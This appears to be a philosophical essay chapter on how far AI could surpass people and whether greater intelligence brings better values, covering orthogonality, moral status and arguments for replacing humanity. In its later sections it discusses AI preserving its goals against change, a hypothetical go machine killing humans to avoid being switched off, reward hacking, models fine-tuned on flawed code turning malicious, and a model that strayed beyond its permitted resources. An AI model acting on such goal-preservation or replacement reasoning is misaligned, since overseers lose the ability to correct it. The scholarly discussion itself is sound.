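In all of these cases, people had posed the problem, often long ago. The discovery described in Anthropic's September 2026 announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, is a partial exception. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes, and Anthropic wanted to know whether AI could find other useful systems like it. About 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a string of short repeats next to two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for a protein that nobody had identified. Anthropic's scientists gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments, but the agents decided which leads to follow, which is closer to choosing a problem than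 anything in the mathematical cases.

Other researchers had already described the enzyme itself. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic says Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the wider system, including the repeats and the extra protein. Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had studied the system for four years without publishing and had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic denies that its discovery came from his team's work. A Stanford group had also independently described a similar system.

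If Anthropic is right, Claude and the Copenhagen team made the same discovery separately, and Claude needed 21 hours for a search that had taken people much longer, but if Mestre is right, the model may have repeated what a user had told it. The result would look the same in either case, so outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing what the model had seen. Buckmaster's complaint about Navier–Stokes raises the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the underlying question as whether scientists can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work.

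Biology also has no equivalent of Lean. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, but other scientists hadn't yet reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them. The early experiments suggest the system might be programmable, as CRISPR is. Nobody yet knows what it does in nature, so it could lead to a new medical technology or prove to be a minor curiosity about viruses.

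## In which other capacities could AI surpass people, and how far?

About 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours on the search that found the enzyme system. That comes to nearly 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. Even if no agent was cleverer than a good biologist, together they finished in less than a day.

### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three ways a mind could greatly exceed ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book, summarises them.

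A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. It would still have to wait for events in the outside world. If it ran at 10,000 times human speed, a six-month drug trial would seem to last 5,000 years.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. It does best at jobs that split into parts, such as searching a database. Some jobs don't split well. For example, ten people looking for the same fact online will find it only a little sooner than one person, while someone working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time.

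A quality superintelligence, even one no faster than we are, can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, just as people can do work that no number of chimpanzees could.

Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so in the long run they could all do the same things. He was confident that machines could far surpass people because of what they are made of. Electronic components switch about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. A computer can also fill a warehouse, whereas the skull limits the size of a brain. People can edit a program, give it another program's memories, or copy it in minutes with all its skills intact, whereas each new surgeon has to be trained from the beginning.

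These figures describe parts and copies, and we can't multiply them to find out how capable the whole would be. One commenter on the guide points out that the world has thousands of times as many trained composers as eighteenth-century Vienna but not thousands of Mozarts. He estimates that significant advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, and blames the limited attention scientists can give to one another's work. Another commenter, who experiments on graphene, thinks the easy discoveries were made first. His first experiment was simple, and each one after it had to be harder. Both explanations suggest that a million AI scientists would achieve much less than a million times as much as one. But the second commenter also asks whether science would go as fast today with only as many scientists as in the 1700s, and it almost certainly wouldn't.

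### Could a machine think what no person can?

Quality is the least clear of the three forms of superintelligence, and it may not be a separate form. A person with enough paper and time can carry out the steps of any computer program, so a reader in *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* asks whether a quality superintelligence would just be a very fast one.

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, defends this idea most fully. He told Patel in a 2022 interview, *David Deutsch*, that no AI will be fundamentally more intelligent than people. He argues that the brain is a universal computer, meaning it can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. If a machine has more speed or memory, we can use the same technology to extend our own thinking.

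There may still be ideas that we couldn't grasp with any amount of speed and memory. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper already do. If we lack something else, then part of the world is inexplicable to us however hard we try, and Deutsch thinks believing in such a realm is no better than believing in Greek gods. He concludes that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain.

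*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar conjecture about AI, that people could understand the concepts an AI system uses if they had enough time, memory aids and good explanations. If the conjecture is false, some of those concepts are "alien concepts", which affect what the system does but which people could never understand.

Even if Deutsch is right, a difference in speed can decide the outcome in practice. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second, and that an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each. Someone who carried out one instruction a second would need about 100,000 years to reproduce one second of Deep Blue's computation. In Deutsch's sense, Garry Kasparov could have played every move that Deep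 Blue played, but he lost their 1997 match. Deutsch concedes that some problems would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that people will in practice fail to comprehend some of a superintelligence's explanations, even if they could comprehend them with infinite time.

Carrying out a calculation is also different from understanding it. One of Deutsch's readers says he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic in kindergarten without any idea why anyone would want to. In a milder example, computers have checked every line of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge hasn't mastered some of the steps. Mathematicians will probably understand the proof eventually, as Deutsch would expect, but by then AI systems may have produced many more like it.

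Universality also doesn't mean that all minds will find the same ideas. Every physicist in 1905 could have understood special relativity, and many soon did, but Einstein published it first. A machine that reached important ideas decades before us would have a great advantage, even if it could teach us all of them.

The comparison with Greek gods is the weakest part of Deutsch's argument. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make quantum theory supernatural. Deutsch also has to show that people have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees haven't, and that there are no higher thresholds. He may be right, but if there were an idea that no person could have, we probably wouldn't notice that we lacked it.

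Deutsch doubts that today's language models will lead to general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he would change his mind about a model that solved quantum gravity and explained why it chose that problem.

### How much room is there above us?

A superintelligence couldn't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because perfect play guarantees each side at least a draw. Draughts is far harder, but in 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that it too ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

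Chess leaves more room. Players have Elo ratings, and if one player's rating is D points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The best programs are roughly 700 points ahead of the best people, though the two groups so rarely meet that the gap is uncertain. With D at 700, the formula gives 0.017, which is about three draws and 97 losses in a hundred games. But there may not be another 700 points to gain. When the best programs play each other from the normal starting position, they nearly always draw, so organisers make them start from lopsided ones.

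Moravec's article helps explain why AI has more room to surpass people in some capacities than in others. He estimated that the retina does the work of a computer running a billion instructions a second. Since the brain is about 100,000 times as large, he put the whole brain at a hundred trillion instructions a second. But people doing arithmetic manage less than one. A computer as powerful as the brain could therefore be more than a hundred trillion times as fast as us at arithmetic while only matching us at sight, because evolution shaped our brains for seeing rather than arithmetic.

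Some problems have limits that apply to every mind. Weather is chaotic, so small errors in measuring it today become large errors in the forecast. If errors doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would extend useful forecasts by only about 20 days. The real gain would be smaller because the smallest errors grow fastest. Meteorologists think it may be impossible to predict a particular day's weather more than two or three weeks ahead.

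Other problems have too many possible solutions to check. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 60 cities has about 7 × 10^79 routes to choose from, nearly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe, and a 61st city would multiply the number by 60. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that no method can always find the best route quickly. But most real cases are easier than the worst ones. In 2006, mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. A delivery company also doesn't need the shortest route, only a better one than its rivals have. Similarly, people can prepare for storms they can't predict by building strong roofs.

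### Moravec's flood

Moravec pictured computers' growing abilities as water slowly rising over a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memory are in the lowlands, which flooded in the mid-twentieth century. The water had reached the foothills, where he placed chess and theorem proving, by 1998. The highest peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which feel easy to us because our ancestors' survival depended on them. Moravec expected the water to cover these too within another half-century, or by about 2048.

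He also predicted that home computers would match the brain's hundred trillion instructions a second before 2030. That was a good forecast, since by 2025 the best gaming graphics cards did about a hundred trillion simple calculations a second. But nobody has made a gaming computer as capable as a person, so raw power wasn't enough.

AI does not seem to have progressed like a real flood, which would cover all the foothills before it reached a peak. AI systems seem to have reached part of social interaction, one of the peaks, in late 2025, months before they began to solve famous problems in mathematics, which is in the foothills. So we probably can't describe AI's progress by one number, as we could describe a flood by the height of its water.

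### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI model trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

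The AI models moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. They also beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Many of them then spent eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind. Even the best of the 275 people tested in these rounds scored below the AI models' average.

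In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7p more than people who had talked about something else. Those who had talked to Claude gave 21p more.

The AI models' lead over coached debaters in persuasion looks like speed superintelligence on a small scale. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write short messages at human speed, this lead disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and accurate claims worked no better than inaccurate ones.

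This suggests that people's reading speed limits how persuasive AI can become, however fast it writes. Increasing the number of claims per conversation from about 12 to 37 made the AI models roughly four points more persuasive. If the pattern continued, tripling the number again would add another four points, but participants would have to read nearly 6,000 words, which takes about 25 minutes. AI might find better arguments instead, but the results from these models don't show that it would.

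Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. All the conversations were between strangers and in writing, so we don't know how persuasive the AI models would be compared with a trusted friend or a good speaker in the same room.

### Reading and managing emotions

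In 2025, the psychologist Katja Schlegel and two colleagues gave six language models five tests of emotional intelligence designed for people. A typical question describes a situation, such as a colleague taking credit for someone's work, and asks what the person probably feels or what would be best to do. The models got 81% right on average, compared with 56% for the people in earlier studies. GPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, which were about as difficult as the originals when people took them.

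So the models' answers showed a great deal of knowledge about emotions, but choosing the best response from a list is easier than calming someone who is shouting. The canvassing experiment is closer to real life, and its participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. Their ratings measured how the conversation felt to them, which is what matters if the aim is to comfort someone. The ratings don't show that the AI felt anything, or that it would notice when a friend was hiding their unhappiness.

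### Practical wisdom

Wisdom is harder to test because people agree less about what it is. The psychologist Paul Baltes and his colleagues asked people to think aloud about dilemmas, such as a fifteen-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. A simple "no" earned a low score. People scored higher if they considered, for example, that the girl might be dying or might live where marrying at that age is normal. In 2020, researchers led by Igor Grossmann agreed that wisdom combines moral aims with habits of thought such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge and considering other people's points of view.

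By these standards, an AI adviser has one built-in advantage, which is that the problems it advises on are always someone else's. Grossmann and Ethan Kross found that people reason more wisely about a friend's unfaithful partner than about their own. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly higher than that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist.

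But the raters judged the advice before anyone had followed it, and AI's research ideas also looked best before anyone had tried them. It may take twenty years to find out whether advice about a marriage was good, so a model can't practise giving it as it practises chess. Part of wisdom is also knowing when not to answer, and Grossmann and several AI researchers argued in 2024 that AI systems were poor at this kind of self-monitoring. I know of no test that would show a machine to be wiser than the wisest people, and it isn't clear who could mark such a test.

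### Bodily skill

Machines have long been stronger and faster than people, and some are now more skilful in narrow tasks. In 2023, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. The drone had an advantage because people take about a fifth of a second to react, which is a long time at racing speed.

Manual dexterity is a harder problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list it, along with making sense of everyday scenes, among the things that people do effortlessly and AI systems still struggle with. The palm side of a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and robots have no internet-sized source of data on sensations such as a plate slipping. Still, Claude's score at controlling a simulated robot more than doubled between September and November. A model can practise any number of times in a simulator, but the simulator only approximates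 the friction, wear and clutter of a real kitchen.

How far robots could surpass us again depends on the task. A robot surgeon might make far finer cuts than any human hand can. But a robot couldn't load a dishwasher much better than a careful person does, though it could do it faster and without getting bored.

### Being someone's parent

Some of what people value in one another isn't an ability. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick observed that we may come to love someone for certain characteristics, but we don't transfer that love to the next person who scores higher on them. A robot could read bedtime stories much better than a girl's father does, but that wouldn't make it her father, and she would still want him at her school play.

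The same is true of citizenship. A visiting economist may understand a country's tax system better than any of its voters, but that doesn't make her one of them. Being a fellow citizen means living under the same laws and sharing responsibility for them.

These relational goods depend on who someone is to us and what we have been through together. An AI system might one day acquire some of them if it had shared a person's life for thirty years and could care about someone. But they would come from those thirty years, so a more capable model released the following week wouldn't have them.

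Most services aren't like this. Patients want the safest surgeon, whether human or AI. Many jobs are a mixture. A nurse may be valuable both for finding a vein at the first attempt and for being a person who has chosen to sit with a frightened patient. AI could surpass her at finding veins without replacing her as human company.

### Is every gap temporary?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that people will keep some advantages as long as human minds and AI systems are built differently, but Moravec expected AI to match or surpass people in every capacity.

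Two minds with different designs are unlikely to have the same pattern of strengths, but one could still match or beat the other at everything. AI systems can also work around many of their weaknesses. For example, a language model that is bad at long division can call a calculator. So it is hard to name an ability we can be confident machines will never match.

The many gaps that have closed are weaker evidence for Moravec's view than they seem, because researchers tend to measure the gaps they think they can close and then work on those. Other gaps may last because closing them isn't worth the cost. More than a century after cars replaced horses on roads, mules are still a good way to carry supplies up steep mountain paths. Engineers could probably build a machine that did it better, but there isn't much demand for one.

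## Would greater intelligence bring better values or greater worth?

A machine could outperform people at every task and still pursue terrible goals, or have no more moral worth than a pocket calculator. Anyone who expects AI to be morally superior to us therefore has to show that greater intelligence brings better values, greater worth, or both. Values and worth are separate, since a newborn baby has a strong claim to our protection but no values yet, and a kind person has no greater right to medical treatment than a selfish one.

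### The orthogonality thesis

Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that AI systems will become safer and more moral as they become more capable. The best-known argument against it is the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. If a student wants good marks only to become a doctor, and wants to become a doctor only to relieve suffering, then relieving suffering is her final goal.

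Bostrom imagines machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi forever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. By "intelligence" he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, so the paperclip machine could be brilliant at physics, engineering and politics and use these abilities only to make paperclips. He allows a few exceptions to the idea that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with a strong desire to be stupid would soon make itself less intelligent.

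The thesis draws support from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. A reader's comment on Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* gives the example of someone who wants a glass of gin and learns that the glass contains petrol. She no longer wants to drink it, but she still wants gin. For Hume, knowledge corrects our choice of means but doesn't determine what we ultimately want.

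Bostrom thinks his thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. Even if the belief that cruelty is wrong motivates everyone who holds it, a machine could have other desires strong enough to override it, or be extremely intelligent without ever forming the belief. Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man might still be an excellent planner who schedules all his dental work for Tuesdays.

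This defence makes the thesis harder to refute but less informative. If intelligence is only skill at finding ways to achieve goals, it is unsurprising that it doesn't determine what those goals are. People who expect a superintelligence to be good usually take intelligence to also include thinking well about what is worth doing.

### Could a better reasoner discover what is right?

Philosophers influenced by Immanuel Kant think that some things are worth wanting and others aren't, and that we can tell which by reasoning. If so, rational beings who kept learning might come to want the same things. A work published by Oxford University Press suggests one way this could happen. Almost every goal gives an agent a reason to seek knowledge. Superintelligences trying to understand the universe completely might discover a purpose behind it, or some other source of value, and change their goals to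 fit.

*Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral truths to mathematical ones. Mathematicians who disagree about other things still agree that there is no largest prime number, and intelligent aliens presumably would too. If moral truths are real in the same sense, people and AI have "a decent chance" of agreeing about them. Agreement still wouldn't be certain, because what these truths are and how anyone discovers them would remain open questions.

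Agreement about what is right wouldn't be enough either. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains that three claims must all be true before we could rely on a superintelligence to be good:

1. There are objective moral facts, which don't depend on the agent's own goals (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are (he calls this moral cognitivism).
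3. Any such agent that learns them will act on them (moral internalism).

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If the last claim is false, a machine might know that killing is wrong and kill anyway, just as a burglar breaks in despite knowing that burglary is illegal.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung reports a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in this area accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. The share who favoured both must lie between about 7% and 41%. It would be 27% if the two opinions were unrelated, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make it lower. Philosophers' opinions can't settle the question, but only a minority of these specialists favoured both views, even though most believe in moral facts.

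Dung also argues that internalism is less reassuring than it sounds. Internalists usually accept that there could be a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers on what we owe one another but feels no inclination to do any of it. They say that she isn't making sincere moral judgements, perhaps because she doesn't mean by "ought" what the rest of us mean. They could say the same of a machine that wrote "killing is wrong" and then killed everyone. So we can't use internalism to predict that a superintelligence will be good unless we already know that it will make sincere moral judgements.

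Perhaps a mind can't become very intelligent without coming to care about morality. Dung discusses a 2020 argument by the philosopher Peter Railton, who pointed to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths and argued that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. If he is right, a system with high general intelligence might have moral sensitivity that is hard to remove without damaging its other abilities.

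*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar objection to the paperclip story. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together because both serve survival and growth, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to doubt that evolution would produce a brilliant paperclip maximiser. But it doesn't show that the values that come with intelligence are good, since a fox's intelligence and values also evolved together and foxes still kill hens.

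Dung replies to Railton that understanding morality is different from wanting to act on it. A superintelligence might give better answers to moral questions than anyone alive and still have no motive to follow them, just as confidence tricksters are often very good at knowing what their victims feel and still cheat them. People rated GPT-4o's moral advice highly, but those ratings don't show what the model would do if it had power over them.

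Even if superintelligences did converge on the true morality, it might not favour us, so they could have better values than ours and still be very bad for us. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers the possibility that maximising pleasure is the right thing to do. A perfectly moral machine would then have strong reasons to rearrange all matter into whatever form produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are probably far from the best design. Machines designed to be friendly to people might also one day conclude that people don't matter, according to an Oxford University Press publication.

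### Müller and Cannon's objection

The usual argument that AI threatens humanity's survival has two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept both premises but argue that the word "intelligence" has a different sense in each. To escape our control, a machine would need general intelligence, like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

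A generally intelligent being can also think about its goals. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon then imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the program that beat Lee Sedol. People who worry about such a machine suppose it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they also suppose it would never conclude that some things are more important than winning at go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, since they see no reason why a machine that can think about its power supply couldn't also ask whether go is worth the trouble.

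Häggström answers that the machine could consider the thought but would reject it. Greater intelligence makes some claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, harder to believe because they are false. If the machine's only standard of good and bad is how many games it wins, nothing is more important than winning by that standard.

The same reasoning explains why a machine might refuse to change its goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser evaluates whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only criterion for choosing between the goals is the number of paperclips, and switching would usually mean fewer of them, so it would keep its current goal. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and expects agents with almost any final goal to have a reason to preserve that goal.

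An AI that would normally protect its final goals may sometimes have reason to change them. In Häggström's example, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal. Bostrom adds that an agent whose goals others can inspect might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that they would trust it enough to trade. This could make it more plausible that, as Moravec hoped, machines would be decent because cheats lose business. But it gives a machine no reason to adopt the goal of keeping promises to people too weak to offer it anything.

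People seem to change their final goals, as when a banker gives away his money and becomes a monk. Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be biological drives, like those for food and air, which we don't revise, or that people and machines may differ in this respect. Häggström thinks our goals are flexible partly because we don't know clearly what we want. If so, an AI system that learned from human writing and had no single clear goal might be flexible too.

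Häggström's reply works best for a machine that judges everything by one fixed standard, and he admits that assuming such a machine is possible is somewhat circular. So Müller and Cannon have found a gap in the argument, since anyone who uses it must also show that a machine able to reflect on its goals would keep bad ones. But they haven't shown that it would adopt good ones. They accept that badly designed instrumental AI could do great damage, and that they may be wrong about the rest.

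Häggström credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of picturing a machine's goal as a point that moves while the machine reflects. The point could stop almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if all superintelligences converge on the true morality. Between these extremes, there might be a limited number of stopping places, some good for us and some bad, and designers would then have to start the machine close to a good one.

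### What AI systems show about ability and conduct

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises people who go from claiming that a superintelligence could have bad goals to assuming that it probably will. Bostrom's philosophical arguments support only the first claim. We can't infer how many surgeons hate their patients from the fact that a surgeon could. How likely bad goals are depends on how people build AI systems.

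Many systems learn by reinforcement, and Dung takes this as some evidence that goals and ability are independent in practice. Developers choose what to reward, and similar methods can train a program to pursue almost any reward. In a boat-racing game that OpenAI used in 2016, a program learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly because this earned more points than finishing the race. The program became very good at scoring points, but its developers wanted it to finish the race. Dung leaves open whether every kind of reward could produce abilities as broad as a superintelligence's, and whether the point applies to systems that learn in other ways.

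Language models give more mixed evidence. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws that the user wasn't told about. Afterwards it sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, or said that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and the original model never did. This extra training was tiny compared with the training that had given the model its abilities, so a small change can make a capable model behave much worse. But the experiment also suggests that a model's values are connected, because learning one kind of bad behaviour brought others with it. The same may be true of good behaviour.

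Newer models haven't consistently behaved better or worse than older ones. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it called the model more capable than its predecessors and the best aligned, meaning its behaviour came closest to what the company intended. But Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks and resources.

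The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that good conduct doesn't come automatically with ability, but it proves little else. A more capable system has more ways to misbehave, so a weaker one may behave well only because it can't do otherwise. A model may also break a rule because it has misunderstood what the user wanted, as Zvi Mowshowitz found with the November version of Astra. And staying within limits is a test of obedience, which a bad agent might pass and a good one might sometimes fail. To find out how ability affects values, researchers would have to train many models of different abilities in the same way and give them all the same tests.

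### Does a greater mind have a higher moral status?

A being has moral status if its interests count morally for their own sake. A valuable painting has none, because we protect it for the sake of the people who enjoy it. Whether moral value follows from intelligence, as Faggella suggests, depends on what gives a being moral status, and philosophers disagree about that.

One view, usually associated with Kant, is that everyone who can act for reasons has the same moral status. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, compared this equality to being inside a circle, where a point near the centre is no more inside than a point near the edge. On this view, a superintelligence that could act for reasons would have the same moral status as an ordinary adult. The view has difficulty with newborn babies, who can't yet reason about what to do. We could include them because of what they will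 later be able to do, or because of the kind of being they are. We could also lower the requirement, but then many animals would meet it too.

Greater minds might also have a higher moral status that we lack. In 2009, the philosopher Allen Buchanan doubted that even greatly enhanced people would have a higher status than the rest of us. The ability to give reasons and respond to them seems to be enough for full status, and having more of that ability doesn't seem to raise it. That may be right, but like Deutsch's claim that there are no higher thresholds of understanding, it is hard for us to check, because we might lack the abilities needed to recognize a higher level.

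In his 2019 book *How to Count Animals*, the Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that moral status comes in degrees and depends on mental capacities such as self-awareness and the ability to make complex plans. On his view, a person counts for more than a dog, and a dog for more than a fish, even if they would suffer the same harm. Kagan accepts that a being with much greater capacities than ours might count for more than we do. The view also seems to imply that gifted adults count for more than ordinary ones, but he suggests that in practice we should use only a few broad levels, so that small differences between people don't affect how we treat them. Babies would rank low unless what they could become also counts.

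Of these views, Kagan's gives the most support to the idea that a superintelligence would matter more than we do. But if status depends on several capacities, someone has to decide how to combine them. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) shows one way to do this, though its formula measures how much an AI system seems to have a mind, not its moral status. Shiller scores five traits from 1 to 3: stable goals, a consistent personality, skill at acting in an environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. He then adds the scores, squares the total and divides by 225.

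A brilliant system with the lowest score for everything except intelligence would total 7, which gives 49/225, or 22%. A robot pet with a middling score for every trait would total 10, which gives 100/225, or 44%, making it about twice as minded as the brilliant system by this measure. Nothing can score above 100%, so a superintelligence couldn't score higher than a person with top marks for all five traits. Different weights or a scale without a ceiling would give different results.

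Peter Singer, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, bases moral status on sentience, the capacity to suffer or enjoy things. He argues that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them, so a baby's pain matters as much as a professor's equally bad pain. But he thinks it is worse to kill someone who is aware of having a future and has plans for it, which implies that killing a newborn is less wrong in itself than killing an adult. Many people find this conclusion unacceptable.

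If Singer is right, a machine that had proved every known theorem but felt nothing would have no moral status, and a superintelligence that could suffer would have the same claim to relief as a person in the same pain. Its intelligence would matter only indirectly, for example if a richer mental life gave it more to lose.

### Minds that could gain more than we do

A being could also have stronger claims than ours without having a higher moral status. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom distinguish "super-patients", which have a higher moral status than people, from "super-beneficiaries", which get more well-being than people from the same resources. A digital mind could be a super-beneficiary because it runs faster, costs less to keep alive, or feels more intense pleasure. For example, if running a digital mind cost as much as feeding a person,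 but the mind lived a thousand times faster, the same money would buy a thousand times as much life.

If resources should go wherever they do the most good, such minds might have a claim to nearly everything. But Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could satisfy almost everyone. Suppose digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and people keep 0.01%. For someone who cares only about total well-being, this is 0.01% worse than giving digital minds everything. People would still have more than they have today if AI made the world more than ten thousand times richer. Bostrom had suggested a similar compromise in his 2014 book, in which we keep the Milky Way and give up the other hundred billion galaxies to producing pleasure.

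These proposals show that we could keep something even if AI systems had very strong claims. But such a compromise would last only as long as the more powerful side respected it.

Digital minds may also be numerous. Shiller estimates that hundreds of millions of AI systems could have the outward signs of a mind by the early 2030s, and billions by 2050, though his range of uncertainty covers several powers of ten. It isn't clear how to count them, since one model running on one group of computers might provide a hundred people with virtual friends. If every individual were entitled to an equal share of something, the combined share of those virtual friends would depend on whether they were one mind or a hundred.

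### Shiller's argument for replacing humanity

In a 2017 article, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Derek Shiller argued that we should eventually make way for artificial creatures. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If we can give future generations a much better world at a fairly small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it.
2. In the not-too-distant future, we will probably be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and mental traits we choose.
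3. We could therefore create creatures with much better lives than human beings have.
4. The planet's resources are limited, so whatever future humans use won't be available to these creatures.
5. We could let our species come to an end at a fairly small cost to people alive now.

So we should bring about our own extinction and leave the planet to creatures with better lives.

This argument for replacement, unlike Faggella's, doesn't depend on ranking beings by intelligence. Its premises would support replacing us with artificial creatures of ordinary human intelligence if they had no diseases and a cheerful temperament, but not with a superintelligence that spent its existence in despair. Intelligence matters to the argument only if it makes a creature's life better, and it might not.

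The premise about limited resources is weaker than it looks. If artificial creatures can live in space, as Moravec expected, they would give up very little by leaving the Earth to humans. Under Bostrom's compromise, they would give up one galaxy in a hundred billion. The argument also assumes that it doesn't matter who has the good lives. Parents who want their own children to have a good future wouldn't usually think it an improvement if happier robots took their children's place.

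### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

If the creatures weren't conscious, their lives couldn't go well or badly for them, at least on the view that well-being requires experience. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists consciousness first among the things he would want in a successor, and thinks losing it might be a total loss. He notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, that today's AI systems have nothing like them, and that AI of this kind may not need them. Shiller wrote in his 2026 report that current AI systems might have moral status, but only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet their requirements in some non-obvious way.

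Faggella's case for replacement also depends on the machines being conscious. At his symposium, according to Vox, he described consciousness as a flame and humanity as a torch that carries it, and asked whether AI might carry it much further. If the machines felt nothing, handing over the world to them would put the flame out. We might not be able to tell from their behavior, just as we can't tell from a symphony whether its composer cared about it. If people discovered the mistake only after giving up control, they might not be able to correct it.

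Of Alexander's other conditions, some curiosity would survive in almost any intelligent machine, since even a paperclip maximiser would study physics to build better machines. Music is less likely to survive, because it may be a by-product of how human brains work, and a machine that developers had optimised ruthlessly for one goal might have no use for it.

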